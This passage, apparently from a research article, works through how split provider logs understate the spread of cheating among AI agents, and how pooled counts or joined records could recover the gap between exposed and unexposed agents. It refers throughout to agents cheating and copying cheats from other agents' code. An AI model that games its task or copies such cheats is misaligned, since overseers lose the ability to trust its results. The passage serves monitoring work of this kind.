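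Missing links also shrink the measured difference between agents with a cheating neighbour and those without. Suppose half of 1,000 agents have exactly one cheating neighbour, with Vaid's rates of 44% for these exposed agents and 2% for the others. If each provider can see only neighbours in its own log, it recognises about a quarter of the exposed agents and counts the rest as unexposed. The apparent rate among unexposed agents then rises from 2% to 20%, so the gap between the two groups shrinks from 42 percentage points to 24.

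Secure aggregation would not restore the full gap, because neither provider can calculate whether both ends of a shared link cheated.

One provider's log is sometimes enough to show that an agent saw a cheat in another agent's code, because the code it reads becomes part of its input. The four providers could then each count the exposed agents, the unexposed agents and the cheaters in each group, and add up their counts. The totals would recover the comparison between 44% and 2%, as long as all four providers recognised the same things as cheating. They would not show which agent wrote a cheat, or whether a hundred agents had copied one note or a hundred different ones.

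To learn that, the providers would have to match the text in one log with the output in another, by comparing codes or joining the records in secure hardware. For a network like Vaid's, the privacy noise would then reduce accuracy only slightly. Hiding one agent adds noise of 8.5 to a count of linked pairs, whereas about 576 of the 768 pairs can't be detected if the logs stay separate.
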